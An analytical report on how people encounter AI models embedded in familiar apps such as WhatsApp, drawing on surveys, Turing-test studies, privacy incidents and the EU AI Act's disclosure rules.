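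The first time people open Meta's AI assistant by accident, an introductory notice gives them a chance to back out. Once they have accepted it, a stray tap may be enough to start an exchange, and someone who doesn't notice the mistake has no reason to delete Meta's copy.

Even rare accidental taps add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a person searches three times a day and taps an AI suggestion by accident once in every 500 searches. The chance of at least one accidental exchange is then about 16% in a month (1 − (499/500)^90) and about 89% in a year. On these assumptions, about one in six people who never wanted to talk to Meta AI would do so in a given month, and a count of monthly users could include them. Beignon and colleagues describe accidental use but did not measure how often it happens, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

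A combined search bar helps people who want to ask a question, because they can type it without first looking for the assistant, but it is worse for people who only want to find a chat.

### Experiments that switch AI on and off

The closest experiment to switching an embedded assistant on and off comes from web search. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear on its results page without the user asking for them. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. They randomly assigned 396 participants to see Google as usual and 374 to see it without AI Overviews, with the remaining results moved up to fill the gap. The extension sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface.

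Google's AI Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.38 links to outside websites when the overview was shown and 0.61 when a browser extension removed it. Agarwal and Sen's later summary of the study put the reduction at 39.8%. Almost all of it came from overviews at the top of the page. When the overview would have appeared lower down, people clicked about equally often with or without it. Google chose where each overview appeared, so differences between the questions may explain part of this pattern, but the result still supports the view that prominence changes behaviour.

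More than 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change to their search page or were unsure. Removing the overviews did not affect how satisfied people were with their searches. Those who lost the feature did not seem to miss it, which weakens the argument that people need it on by default, but keeping it did not make people less satisfied either. The experiment also shows that an AI feature can change what people do without their noticing.

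People in the AI Mode group dropped out at a much higher rate, and some installed other extensions to get ordinary web results back. This suggests that people resist a forced change more when it replaces the tool they know than when it adds to it. The comparison is only exploratory, because those who stayed may already have liked AI more.

No public experiment appears to have randomly switched an assistant on or off in a messaging app and measured what people did. A useful one would compare at least three versions of the app: one with the assistant on, one with it off but with a single invitation to turn it on, and one without it. Researchers would need to record accidental use separately, follow people long enough for curiosity to fade, and ask them afterwards whether they were glad to have the assistant. They would also have to assign whole groups of contacts to the same version, because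 one person with the assistant can bring it into a chat with people who do not have it.

Meta is well placed to run such an experiment because WhatsApp already tests features on limited numbers of users. If most people accepted the invitation, turning the assistant on by default would mainly save them a step. If few accepted it but many used the assistant when it was already on, much of the use would be due to the default. It would then be important to know whether those users were glad to have found the assistant or had mostly opened it by mistake.

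## Who uses a model because it arrived in an app they already had?

Without an experiment that switches an assistant on for some people and off for others, the best evidence on who uses embedded assistants comes from surveys. One of the most useful is the *Generative AI and news report 2025* from the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford. For the report, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2025.

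On average, 34% of these people had used at least one generative AI tool in the previous week, and 22% had used ChatGPT. Among those aged 18 to 24, 47% had used ChatGPT that week, compared with 9% of those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini had a smaller age gap. The researchers found no real gap for Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI, and they think this is likely because both are embedded in products that people of all ages already use.

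### How the mix of users changes

Among 1,000 people from each of those two age groups, the survey's figures would give 470 younger and 90 older weekly ChatGPT users, so older people would be 16% of the 560 users. If 8% of each group used an embedded assistant, it would have 80 users from each, and older people would be half of its users. Their share would be the same at any other rate, as long as both groups used it equally.

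The example leaves out everyone aged 25 to 54 and assumes equal numbers of young and old people, which real populations do not have. If there were three people aged 55 and over for every one aged 18 to 24, the older group would make up about 36% of ChatGPT's users in these two age groups and 75% of the embedded assistant's.

It also describes the mix of users, not their number. In the example, more older people use ChatGPT (90) than the embedded assistant (80). An assistant can have a relatively old audience because it reaches many older people or because few young people use it.

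### Use by product and age in the United States

American data from 2026 point mostly to the second possibility. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, and *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for each chatbot. The table shows the share of adults who say they ever use each one. The last column is the youngest group's figure divided by the oldest group's.

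| Product | Where people find it | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Youngest ÷ oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot | | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | Own app or website | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Claude | Own app or website | 10% | 9% | 4% | 1% | about 10 |
| Gemini | Own app, Gmail, Google Messages | 30% | 34% | 20% | 11% | 2.7 |
| Grok | X, own app | 9% | 10% | 7% | 3% | 3.0 |
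| Copilot | Windows, Office programs | 17% | 22% | 19% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Meta AI | WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram, Messenger | 14% | 17% | 13% | 10% | 1.4 |
| Summaries above search results (read) | Appear on the results page | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% | 1.9 |

Use of Meta AI varies less with age than use of any other chatbot in the table, which fits the Reuters Institute's explanation. But Americans over 65 are almost twice as likely to use ChatGPT as Meta AI, even though they have to seek out ChatGPT. The age differences for Meta AI are small mainly because so few people under 30 use it.

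About 23% of Americans aged 65 and over use some chatbot, and 19% use ChatGPT. If everyone who reported using ChatGPT also reported using a chatbot, about 4% use a chatbot but not ChatGPT. That is roughly one in six older chatbot users, compared with about one in thirteen chatbot users under 30. These shares are only a rough guide to how many people use embedded assistants alone, because the survey figures are rounded and some of these people use other standalone chatbots. The 4% also excludes anyone who first tried Meta AI in Facebook and later moved to ChatGPT, so it may undercount the older people who were introduced to AI by an embedded assistant.

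More older people are using chatbots. Pew found that 12% of Americans over 65 had used one in 2024 and 23% had by 2026, although it changed the wording of its question in between. Among those under 30, the share went from 55% to 66%.

### Other explanations for the small age gap

Low use alone does not produce an age gap as small as Meta AI's, although a product with few users has less room for a large one. Claude, a standalone chatbot, has even fewer users than Meta AI, yet about 10% of adults under 30 use it, compared with only 1% of those over 65.

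Brand familiarity is another possible explanation, but Gemini's age gap counts against it. Older people may distrust a new company's chatbot but readily try one from a company they have known for years. If so, Gemini should have a small age gap, since Google is as familiar as Meta, but adults under 30 are almost three times as likely to use Gemini as those over 65.

Gemini also fits the embedding explanation poorly, since Google has placed it in Gmail and Google Messages. But people can also use Gemini as a standalone app, and those who do may account for most of the survey answers. Older people who read a Google summary or an automatic summary of an email thread may not think of that as using Gemini. Grok has a wide age gap in Pew's data as well, although a Reuters Institute survey found only a minimal one. The age of an app's audience also matters, because an assistant inside the app can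 reach only the people who use it.

Work accounts may explain much of Copilot's reach among older people. Use peaks among Americans aged 30 to 49 and remains high up to 64, then falls by almost half among people over 65, most of whom have retired. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which gives the same survey's full results, also shows that 22% of men and 13% of women use Copilot, while men and women are equally likely to use ChatGPT. An office worker whose employer pays for Copilot did not choose it either, but the employer, and not only Microsoft, made that choice.

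This explanation does not work for Meta AI, because few people need it for their jobs. The most plausible reason for its flat profile is that it is built into apps people already had, though the surveys show an association and cannot rule out that Meta's apps attract people who differ in other ways.

### AI that appears without a request

Embedded features reach more people when they appear without being requested. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 54% of people said they had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the previous week, while 34% had used one of the tools the survey listed. Another 19% did not know whether they had seen such an answer. Exposure depends greatly on whether a company decides to release the feature. In France, where Google had not yet released its AI Overviews, only 29% had seen an AI-generated answer.

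The 34% may include people who did not seek AI out, because the institute's list of standalone tools includes Meta AI, which it describes as AI features within WhatsApp or Instagram. The true gap between the share of people who encountered AI in search and the share who opened a standalone chatbot was therefore probably wider than 20 percentage points.

In the American data, 38% of adults over 65 say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, compared with 23% who use any chatbot and 10% who use Meta AI. There is still an age gap, as 72% of adults under 30 say they read the summaries. Older people may search less often, skip the summaries or not recognise them as AI, and 14% of those over 65 were unsure whether they had read one.

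Deliberate use has since grown quickly. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* added Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six countries. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), a Nieman Lab article by one of the researchers, reports that 51% of people in the original six countries now use a standalone tool every week, and that 57% across the countries surveyed had seen or engaged with AI answers in search. The comparison is rough because the sets of countries may differ, but the two shares are now close, whereas in 2025 many more people encountered AI in search than used a standalone tool.

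Simon calls this "incidental" exposure, as distinct from intentional use. Most of it happens in search. According to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), an online research note summarising the survey, 25% of people had come across AI features on their devices and 21% in social media or messaging apps. The 21% is low, given that Meta had put its assistant in four very widely used apps. Many people may have overlooked the assistant, forgotten it or not counted a button they never used as contact with AI.

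### People who had not gone looking for a chatbot

Meta argues for putting its assistant in existing apps on the grounds that many people would never look for one. About half of American adults say they never use a chatbot. When Pew asked them why, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and many cited worries about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use one as a major reason. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

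An embedded assistant gives people who do not know how to begin a way to start. The larger group, who are not interested, get something they had already decided to do without. Some of them might change their minds after trying it, since people cannot always judge a tool they have never used, but these answers are not evidence that they wanted it in their messaging app.

Chatbot use also rises with income. Pew found that 66% of upper-income Americans use a chatbot, against 49% of middle-income and 41% of lower-income Americans. The Reuters Institute found slightly more use among people with more formal education in 2025. These figures cover all chatbots, so they do not show whether free assistants inside familiar apps narrow the difference. If they do, Meta AI's users should be more evenly spread across incomes than ChatGPT's, as they are across ages.

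### Countries where WhatsApp comes first

Awareness of Meta AI varied more between countries than awareness of ChatGPT. In the 2025 survey, 63% of Argentines had heard of Meta AI, compared with between a quarter and a half of people in the European countries. The European figures were lower partly because Meta had released its assistant there only a few months before the survey. Awareness of ChatGPT ranged from 68% in Argentina to 79% in Denmark. Argentines also reported the most weekly use of generative AI and the most contact with AI answers in search (70%).

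Chatbot use for news follows a similar regional pattern. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that the share of people worldwide who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from Southern and Eastern Europe, where people rely more on online platforms for news. Press Gazette reported no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. Among the youngest group, 17% used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest.

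These questions were about standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so they do not show how many people first encountered an AI model in WhatsApp. The institute's other survey covered nine countries, none in Africa or South Asia, and online panels leave out people who are rarely online. There is therefore the least evidence about the people most likely to depend on an embedded assistant.

Meta AI may be the only AI model available to someone whose phone plan covers WhatsApp but not the wider web. This is a strong argument for turning it on by default, because that person gets a free tutor or translator they could not otherwise use. But the same person is least able to compare Meta AI with a rival, and cannot easily leave WhatsApp if they object to it. Asking the assistant a question shows that they wanted an answer, but it is little evidence of whether they prefer Meta's assistant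 to others.

### Use without trust

People in the 2025 survey trusted Meta AI less than the other leading assistants. The Reuters Institute subtracted the share who distrusted each tool from the share who trusted it. ChatGPT scored +12, Gemini +7, Copilot +5 and Meta AI −4. Since 12% of people trusted Meta AI, about 16% distrusted it, and most had no firm view or had not heard of it. The score covers the whole population, so it does not show that Meta AI's own users distrust it.

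People can distrust a tool and still use it because it is convenient. In Simon's account of the 2026 survey, 64% of people said they use AI because it gives them a faster and easier answer, and only 21% because it is more reliable than other sources.

Trust may matter less when the tool is already in front of people. The Reuters Institute found that trust predicts use for news much more closely for chatbots than for social media. The researchers attribute this to people choosing to ask a chatbot, whereas they often come across news on social media while doing something else. If so, one could test how far placement drives use of Meta AI by measuring how closely its use is linked to trust. A weak link would suggest that people use it because it is there, while a link as strong as ChatGPT's would suggest a more considered choice.

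### Remembered use and counted use

All these surveys rely on people to remember what they did and to know what to call it. Someone who tapped a Meta AI suggestion while looking for a friend's message may forget it, report it as use, or not realise that it involved AI. Reuters Institute respondents' uncertainty about search answers hints at this problem. Pew asks whether people "ever" use a chatbot, which puts daily and occasional users in the same group. The Reuters Institute asks about the past week, which better excludes people who tried a tool once, but neither question separates people who opened the assistant on purpose from those who opened it by mistake. The institute also warns that differences of two percentage points or less mean little in its data.

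Companies have records of how people use their assistants, but the totals they publish don't show who uses one because it came with an app they already had. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across the company's apps. Like Snap's figure for My AI, this total does not separate regular users from people who tried the assistant once.

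Accidental use can make up much of a monthly user total even if only a small share of people open the assistant by accident. Suppose a messaging app has 1,000 users, of whom 100 like the assistant and use it every week. The other 900 never want it, but about one in six of them opens it by accident each month, the same rate as in the earlier search example. That adds about 150 people, so the company can report about 250 monthly users, 60% of whom did not mean to use it. Over a single week, only about 37 people open it by accident, so the total falls to 137 and the accidental share to 27%. The true rate of accidents is unknown, but the example shows why a monthly total is a poor measure of choice even when the company counts correctly.

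User counts probably also miss people who see a model's output without sending it anything, such as a member of a WhatsApp group who reads an answer that someone else requested.

Meta's totals would be much more informative if it also published how many people return in a second and third week, how many messages they send, and whether each exchange began with the blue circle, a search suggestion or a group tag. Repeat use that starts from the blue circle would be fairly good evidence that people chose the assistant. With permission to look at their records, researchers could then ask a sample of those users whether they remembered the exchange and had meant to start it.

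## Do people know when they are dealing with AI?

Company records can show that somebody opened an assistant, but not what that person understood about it. Suppose a woman asks her family's WhatsApp group whether she can take two medicines together, and her nephew tags Meta AI and repeats the question. To understand what she is dealing with, she would have to know that an AI model run by Meta wrote the reply, that Meta now has a copy of the question, and that the reply may be wrong.

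People can know that they are dealing with AI, who runs it, what happens to their words or how far to rely on its answers without knowing the other three. Someone may see that a chatbot is answering and still assume that the conversation is private. Survey results on whether people recognise AI are therefore little evidence of whether they know the rest.

### Recognising AI in everyday products

Gallup and Telescope polled 3,975 American adults in late 2024. According to Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025), 99% had used at least one AI-enabled product in the previous week, but nearly two-thirds did not realise it. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* puts the share who did realise at 36%.

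The products in the Gallup poll included weather and navigation apps, streaming services, shopping websites, social media and personal virtual assistants. Only the last resemble a chatbot, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of Americans talk to chatbots without knowing it. Ellyn Maese, a researcher at Gallup, told Axios that people are confused about what is "just a computer program" and what is AI. Someone who says that a weather app is not AI may be using the term more narrowly than Gallup did. The poll is better evidence about features that work in the background, such as automatic suggestions, because their users also have to work out for themselves that AI is involved.

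In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues also asked people how often they think they interact with AI. Some 36% said at least several times a day, including 7% who said almost constantly. Another 30% said between several times a week and about once a day, and 34% said less often. Only about half use chatbots, so at least one adult in six must be someone who doesn't use them but reports interacting with AI several times a week. These people evidently notice AI in other products. But most of the 34% who reported less frequent interaction would count as weekly users on Gallup's definition.

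When Pew asked which technology first comes to mind when people think of AI, 29% named chatbots and only 3% named search engines. Someone who thinks of AI as chatbots could easily fail to recognize a summary at the top of a results page as AI. The Reuters Institute suggests that some of the 19% "don't know" answers in its 2025 survey may come from people who find AI search answers hard to tell apart from ordinary results.

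The 19% includes only people who knew they were unsure. A person who mistook an AI summary for an extract from a website would have answered "no". Some French respondents reported AI answers before Google's AI Overviews reached France. Some of them may have used another search engine, but others may have mistaken an ordinary result for AI.

### Telling a model from a person

AI is easy to recognise in a chat window labelled "Meta AI", but harder to recognise when a business sends AI-written messages under its own name or a friend uses a drafting tool to write a message. Researchers have tested how well people can recognise AI without a label by running versions of the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the standard version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person.

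For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first results 2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants played about 1,000 games of up to five minutes on a screen styled like a messaging app. In some games the model had only brief instructions to pass as human. In others it also had a "persona" prompt telling it to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers then ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human. A machine that judges could not tell from a person would score 50%.

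| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human more often than they picked the real person. Those who used chatbots often or knew more about language models were not reliably better at telling the two apart. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions, and least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences.

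Most of the effect came from the persona, which told the model to pass as human. Ordinary assistants don't have that instruction, so the results show what a company or a fraudster could do with these models, not what happens when someone opens Meta AI. Jones told UC San Diego that people should be much less confident that strangers they meet online are human.

Models can also pass as human in a language with much less training text than English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, preregistered the prediction that Finnish judges would catch ChatGPT 5.2. Of 36 judges, 47% gave the right final verdict, 44% gave the wrong one and the rest were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as proof that a person was writing, but they were right in only two of the 23 exchanges where they relied on this clue. The researchers told the model how long the human's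 answer was so that it could match the length, an advantage it would not have in real life.

People do better in some other settings. In the online game "Human or Not", more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games, but in only 60% of games against a bot, according to a summary in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026). *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) tested group chats by placing people and models in anonymous rooms of four for three minutes. People told humans from models with 72% accuracy, partly because the models' messages were more than three times as long as the human average of about five words. The study had only 17 human participants, 13 of them from computing, and used fairly small models that anyone can download.

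Newer models appear to be harder to spot. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed 3,824 people pairs of written answers to the same question, one from a person and one from a model. People could still tell them apart better than chance, but were much worse at it with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. A simple statistical program that looked at features such as length, typing errors and punctuation picked out the human answer 98% of the time against GPT-4 and 93% against GPT-5. GPT-5 was also better than people at telling the answers apart. Software may therefore be able to recognise AI text that readers cannot, at least in short answers like these.

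When bots are rare, even someone moderately good at spotting them can suspect more real people than bots. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 accounts that write to someone are bots, and that this person spots 60% of the bots but also mistakes a quarter of the real people for bots. They would correctly suspect 30 accounts and wrongly suspect about 238, so about 11% of their suspicions would be right. Telling people to be more alert would make them suspect more real people as well as more bots.

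Knowing someone well may not be enough to tell whether they wrote a message themselves. Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of one researcher's private messages to build a system that imitated that person. Friends and colleagues chatted with both the researcher and the system, and correctly identified the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. Twenty rounds are too few to distinguish this result from guessing, and the topics were set, so participants could not test the system with private memories.

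### Knowing who runs the assistant

Surveys show more about whether people have heard of an assistant than whether they know which company runs it. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 28% of respondents in Denmark and 6% in Japan had heard of Snapchat's My AI. About 45% of people in the United Kingdom and the United States had heard of Copilot, but fewer than 30% had in France, Japan and Argentina.

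People can recognise an assistant's name without knowing which companies provide it. "Meta AI" includes the company's name, but "Copilot" and "My AI" do not. My AI also involves two companies, Snap and OpenAI. A person who knows that WhatsApp has an assistant may not know that Meta owns WhatsApp, or may think the assistant is part of the phone.

The design of group chats could add to the confusion. Knodel and colleagues observe that when people tag Meta AI in a conversation, WhatsApp sometimes presents it much like another user or contact. The woman asking about her medicines would see its reply among messages from her relatives. Even if she recognised it as AI, she might think of it as something her nephew had added to the chat rather than a service run by a company. A survey could test this by showing people such a chat and asking which company received the question.

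### Knowing what happens to one's words

Most regular chatbot users in a UK survey did not know that companies can use their data to train models, or that they can opt out. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 adults in mid-2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About half said that they removed sensitive details before sending a message.

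These were frequent users, most of whom had presumably chosen to use a chatbot. People who come across an assistant in a messaging app have less reason to learn how it works, so they probably know no more than these users do. But the survey is more than two years old, and Pew found that the share of Americans who had heard at least a little about chatbots rose from 72% in August 2024 to 87% in 2026.

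People also carry over expectations from other relationships. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people who use chatbots for mental health. Seven of them thought that health regulations such as HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy, covered these conversations. HIPAA applies only to certain healthcare providers and the businesses that work with them, so it does not cover most chatbots. One person based this belief on the confidentiality forms that therapists had given them to sign. The sample is too small to show how common the belief is, but the interviews show how someone can know that they are talking to AI and still be wrong about privacy.

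*PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of chatbots in group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Slack, in which many participants underestimated how much the bots could access, especially metadata (such as who wrote and when) and deleted messages. Awareness varied a lot between platforms. Participants who understood the risks well usually kept using the bots because they found them useful. Bots on these platforms have different permissions, so the finding does not show that Meta AI can read deleted messages on WhatsApp.

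Knowledge helps people only if they can act on it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, suggests that how people protected their privacy depended on the tools companies gave them, regardless of how much they knew or worried. In WhatsApp, for example, someone who knows that Meta keeps a copy of their questions can erase that copy by typing a command, but cannot remove the assistant.

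### Private conversations on a public feed

In June 2025, people discovered that some users of Meta's new AI app were publishing their conversations with the assistant, apparently by mistake. Meta had released the app that April as a standalone version of its embedded assistant. The app had a public feed called Discover, which Meta described as "a place to share and explore how others are using AI" (The Week, 2025).

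Many posts were harmless requests for pictures, but others were plainly private. SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025) reported posts containing home addresses and information about court cases, and Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) described confessions and medical information. A 404 Media reporter could easily connect almost all the personal conversations to real people because users logged in with their Instagram or Facebook accounts.

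According to DIGIT, Meta said that conversations were private by default and appeared on the feed only if the user chose to share them. This seems to have been literally true, since users had to press a button marked "Share", but some apparently thought that it saved the conversation privately. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, blamed the app's design. Its petition *Meta* (2025), which more than 10,000 people had signed by early July, argued that the app had no clear icons or familiar signals to show that a chat was becoming public, and did too little to slow people down before they posted.

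Nobody published a count of accidental posts, and reporters inferred most of the mistakes from the posts' content. Some people may have shared embarrassing conversations on purpose or as a joke, but few would knowingly publish their home address next to the details of a court case.

These users had chosen to install an AI app with Meta's name on it and knew they were talking to AI, but they still misunderstood who would see their conversations. Publishing was also opt-in, since a conversation appeared on the feed only after the user pressed a button. Pressing it is weak evidence of consent if the user misunderstood what it did.

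### The false claim that Meta AI reads every chat

Other people have made the opposite mistake of believing that the assistant reads far more than it does. A viral warning urged people to turn on Advanced Chat Privacy. One version, which circulated on WhatsApp from about July 2025, claimed that AI "has access to all chats" and could open group messages, see phone numbers and retrieve personal information from people's phones. Fact-checkers in India, the United States and elsewhere rejected similar versions, and WhatsApp replied to one on X in August that "this is not true". Namibia Fact Check's *Viral WhatsApp message claims AI on the platform is a privacy threat* (2025) rated the claim false in September.

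The message was wrong because the assistant receives only what someone sends to it. There is still a real privacy risk, though, because another group member can share someone's words with the assistant unless Advanced Chat Privacy is on. The fact-check's headline treats the idea that AI on WhatsApp is a "privacy threat" as false, but its evidence disproves only the claim that the assistant reads chats unprompted.

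People who believed the message may have turned on a useful setting to guard against an imaginary risk. The setting does not protect what they tell the assistant in its own chat, so someone who turns it on for every conversation still takes a real risk by asking Meta AI about an illness.

The spread of the message does not show how many people believed it, since people also forward warnings just in case. But WhatsApp had added an assistant that people did not request and could not remove, so it may have seemed plausible that the assistant was also reading their messages.

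### Knowing how far to rely on the answers

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 50% of people who had seen AI search answers said they trusted them. Many said they valued the speed of the answers but treated them as a first attempt, and checked other sources on subjects such as health and politics. However, only 33% said they always or often clicked on the links in these answers, while 28% said they rarely or never did.

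Clicking on links is not a reliable sign that people are checking the answers. Among people who trusted the answers, 46% clicked regularly, compared with 20% of people who distrusted them. Those who trusted them may have wanted to read more about something they already believed, or may have come to trust the answers because they clicked and found that the sources agreed.

Confidence in using a chatbot is a separate matter. Pew found that 18% of American adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use one, 22% were somewhat confident and 8% had little or no confidence. Someone who is good at getting answers from a chatbot may still miss the wrong ones.

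To measure whether people know how far to rely on an assistant, researchers would have to compare people's trust in its answers with how accurate those answers are. They could give people a mix of right and wrong answers in an ordinary messaging app, including some that another group member requested, and record which ones people checked. The woman who asked about her medicines would be a good test case, since she might trust the reply more because it came through her nephew.

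## What must people be told by law when they interact with AI?

Disclosure laws deal almost entirely with whether AI wrote the reply, which is only one of the things the woman asking about her medicines needed to know. They require an AI disclosure, a notice telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. The EU has had a general rule of this kind since 2 August 2026. US states have passed narrower ones, mostly aimed at deception in sales or at companion chatbots. China requires labels on AI-generated content.

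### The EU rule

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 50(1), providers must design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with AI, according to the text in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. Providers need not do so if this is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The requirement also doesn't apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses them to report offences.

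Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, less than two weeks before the rule took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), stated that they would apply only after translation and formal adoption. By November the Commission had posted translations on its website and described the guidelines there as adopted. Companies still have good reason to follow them, because the Commission's own AI Office enforces the rule against the largest assistants.

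### Who must give the notice

The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. Meta is therefore the provider of Meta AI. The duty applies whether or not the system is free and wherever the provider is based.

An organisation that uses someone else's system in its work is a "deployer", and Article 50(1) places no duty on it. If a shop switches on a ready-made chatbot, the chatbot's provider has to make sure customers are told they are interacting with AI. The shop becomes a provider if it modifies the system, for example by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name. A person using AI in private life has no duty either, so the nephew who tags Meta AI in the family group does not have to tell his relatives.

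Older products got no extra time. Meta AI, which was already in WhatsApp in Europe, had to comply from 2 August 2026, like any new chatbot. Parliament and the Council gave existing systems a grace period until 2 December 2026, but only for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in generated content.

### Which AI features count

The European Commission applies four conditions: the product must be an AI system, it must be meant for a two-way exchange, the exchange must be direct, and it must be with a human. One prompt and one reply count as an exchange, and the AI may send the first message. An ordinary out-of-office email does not count because it involves no AI.

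Meta AI's chat window, Snapchat's My AI and Copilot's chat clearly meet these conditions, but many other embedded features do not. The Commission excludes spam filters, recommendation systems, automatic translation and tools that complete sentences as people type. It also excludes AI that helps a customer service employee write to a customer, because the customer interacts with the employee and not directly with the AI.

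It is less clear whether Article 50(1) covers AI summaries. It probably does not apply to a summary card that appears above an email thread before the reader has typed anything, because that does not look like a two-way exchange. A Google AI Overview responds to a user's query, which resembles a prompt and a reply. The Commission excludes search tools that find information "without generating or modifying content", but an overview generates text. The Commission's examples mention neither feature, so authorities or courts may have to decide.

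Article 50(2) may still require an AI-generated summary to carry a machine-readable mark, but readers cannot see the mark, and the Commission does not accept it as a notice under Article 50(1). The law may therefore require no visible notice for features that appear without a request, even though people seem to find these harder to recognise as AI than a chat window.

### What the notice must look like

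The provider must tell each person that they are interacting with AI by their first interaction at the latest, and at least once at the start of an interactive session. The law prescribes no wording. Companies can follow a code of practice for machine-readable marks, but providers choose their own measures for notices in chats, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. A chatbot might open with a sentence saying that it is AI, and a voice assistant might say so aloud. The Commission recommends placing the notice near the text box and, where the context calls for it, keeping a label visible throughout.

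Some notices are not enough by themselves:

- a statement in the terms and conditions, in a web address or in technical documentation
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs", which many people would not understand

A company can tell people that they are interacting with AI in its terms and conditions, but not only there, because the European Commission requires a notice that people can easily see, understand and tell apart from other information. The Commission treats a notice as unclear if people can easily miss it in normal use, and it observes that users often do not read terms of use. By the same reasoning, the name "Copilot" would probably not be enough, while "Meta AI" at least contains the word "AI".

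One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier situations, such as health, legal or financial advice, conversations with people in distress, and AI companions that users may become attached to. It also expects reminders for children, older people, people with disabilities and those with lower literacy. A system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it.

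The Commission acknowledges that too many notices can cause "banner blindness", where people stop seeing them. WhatsApp would find it hard to decide when to show one, because the same assistant may answer a question about football and then one about medicines, and only the medical question clearly calls for a reminder.

### When AI is obvious, and to whom

A provider that relies on the obviousness exception must be able to show that it applies. Under the European Commission's two-step approach, the provider identifies who is likely to use the system, including people it did not target, and then considers how well informed and observant an average member of that audience is. The expected level of knowledge and attention is lower if the audience includes children, older people or people with disabilities, and higher if only trained professionals have access.

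The Commission says the exception should apply only where there is "almost no doubt left" that the other party is AI. Knowing that chatbots exist does not mean that people recognise one when they meet it. Jones and Bergen's Turing tests support this.

| Obvious, so no notice needed | Not obvious, so notice needed |
|---|---|
| A coding assistant available only to professional developers | A chatbot embedded in an online platform or help desk, whose replies users may take for a person's |
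| An internal assistant for trained staff who know it is AI | A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal |
| A diagnostic aid for trained health professionals | Realistic avatars or voices in virtual reality |
| Characters in a single-player video game, if every player can tell they are AI | |

An assistant embedded in a messaging app is therefore very unlikely to qualify. *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, likewise assumes that the audience of a generally accessible system includes older people, minors and people with disabilities. *Always read the label*, by the law firm Reed Smith, advises companies to assume that general-purpose chatbots and help-desk assistants will not qualify.

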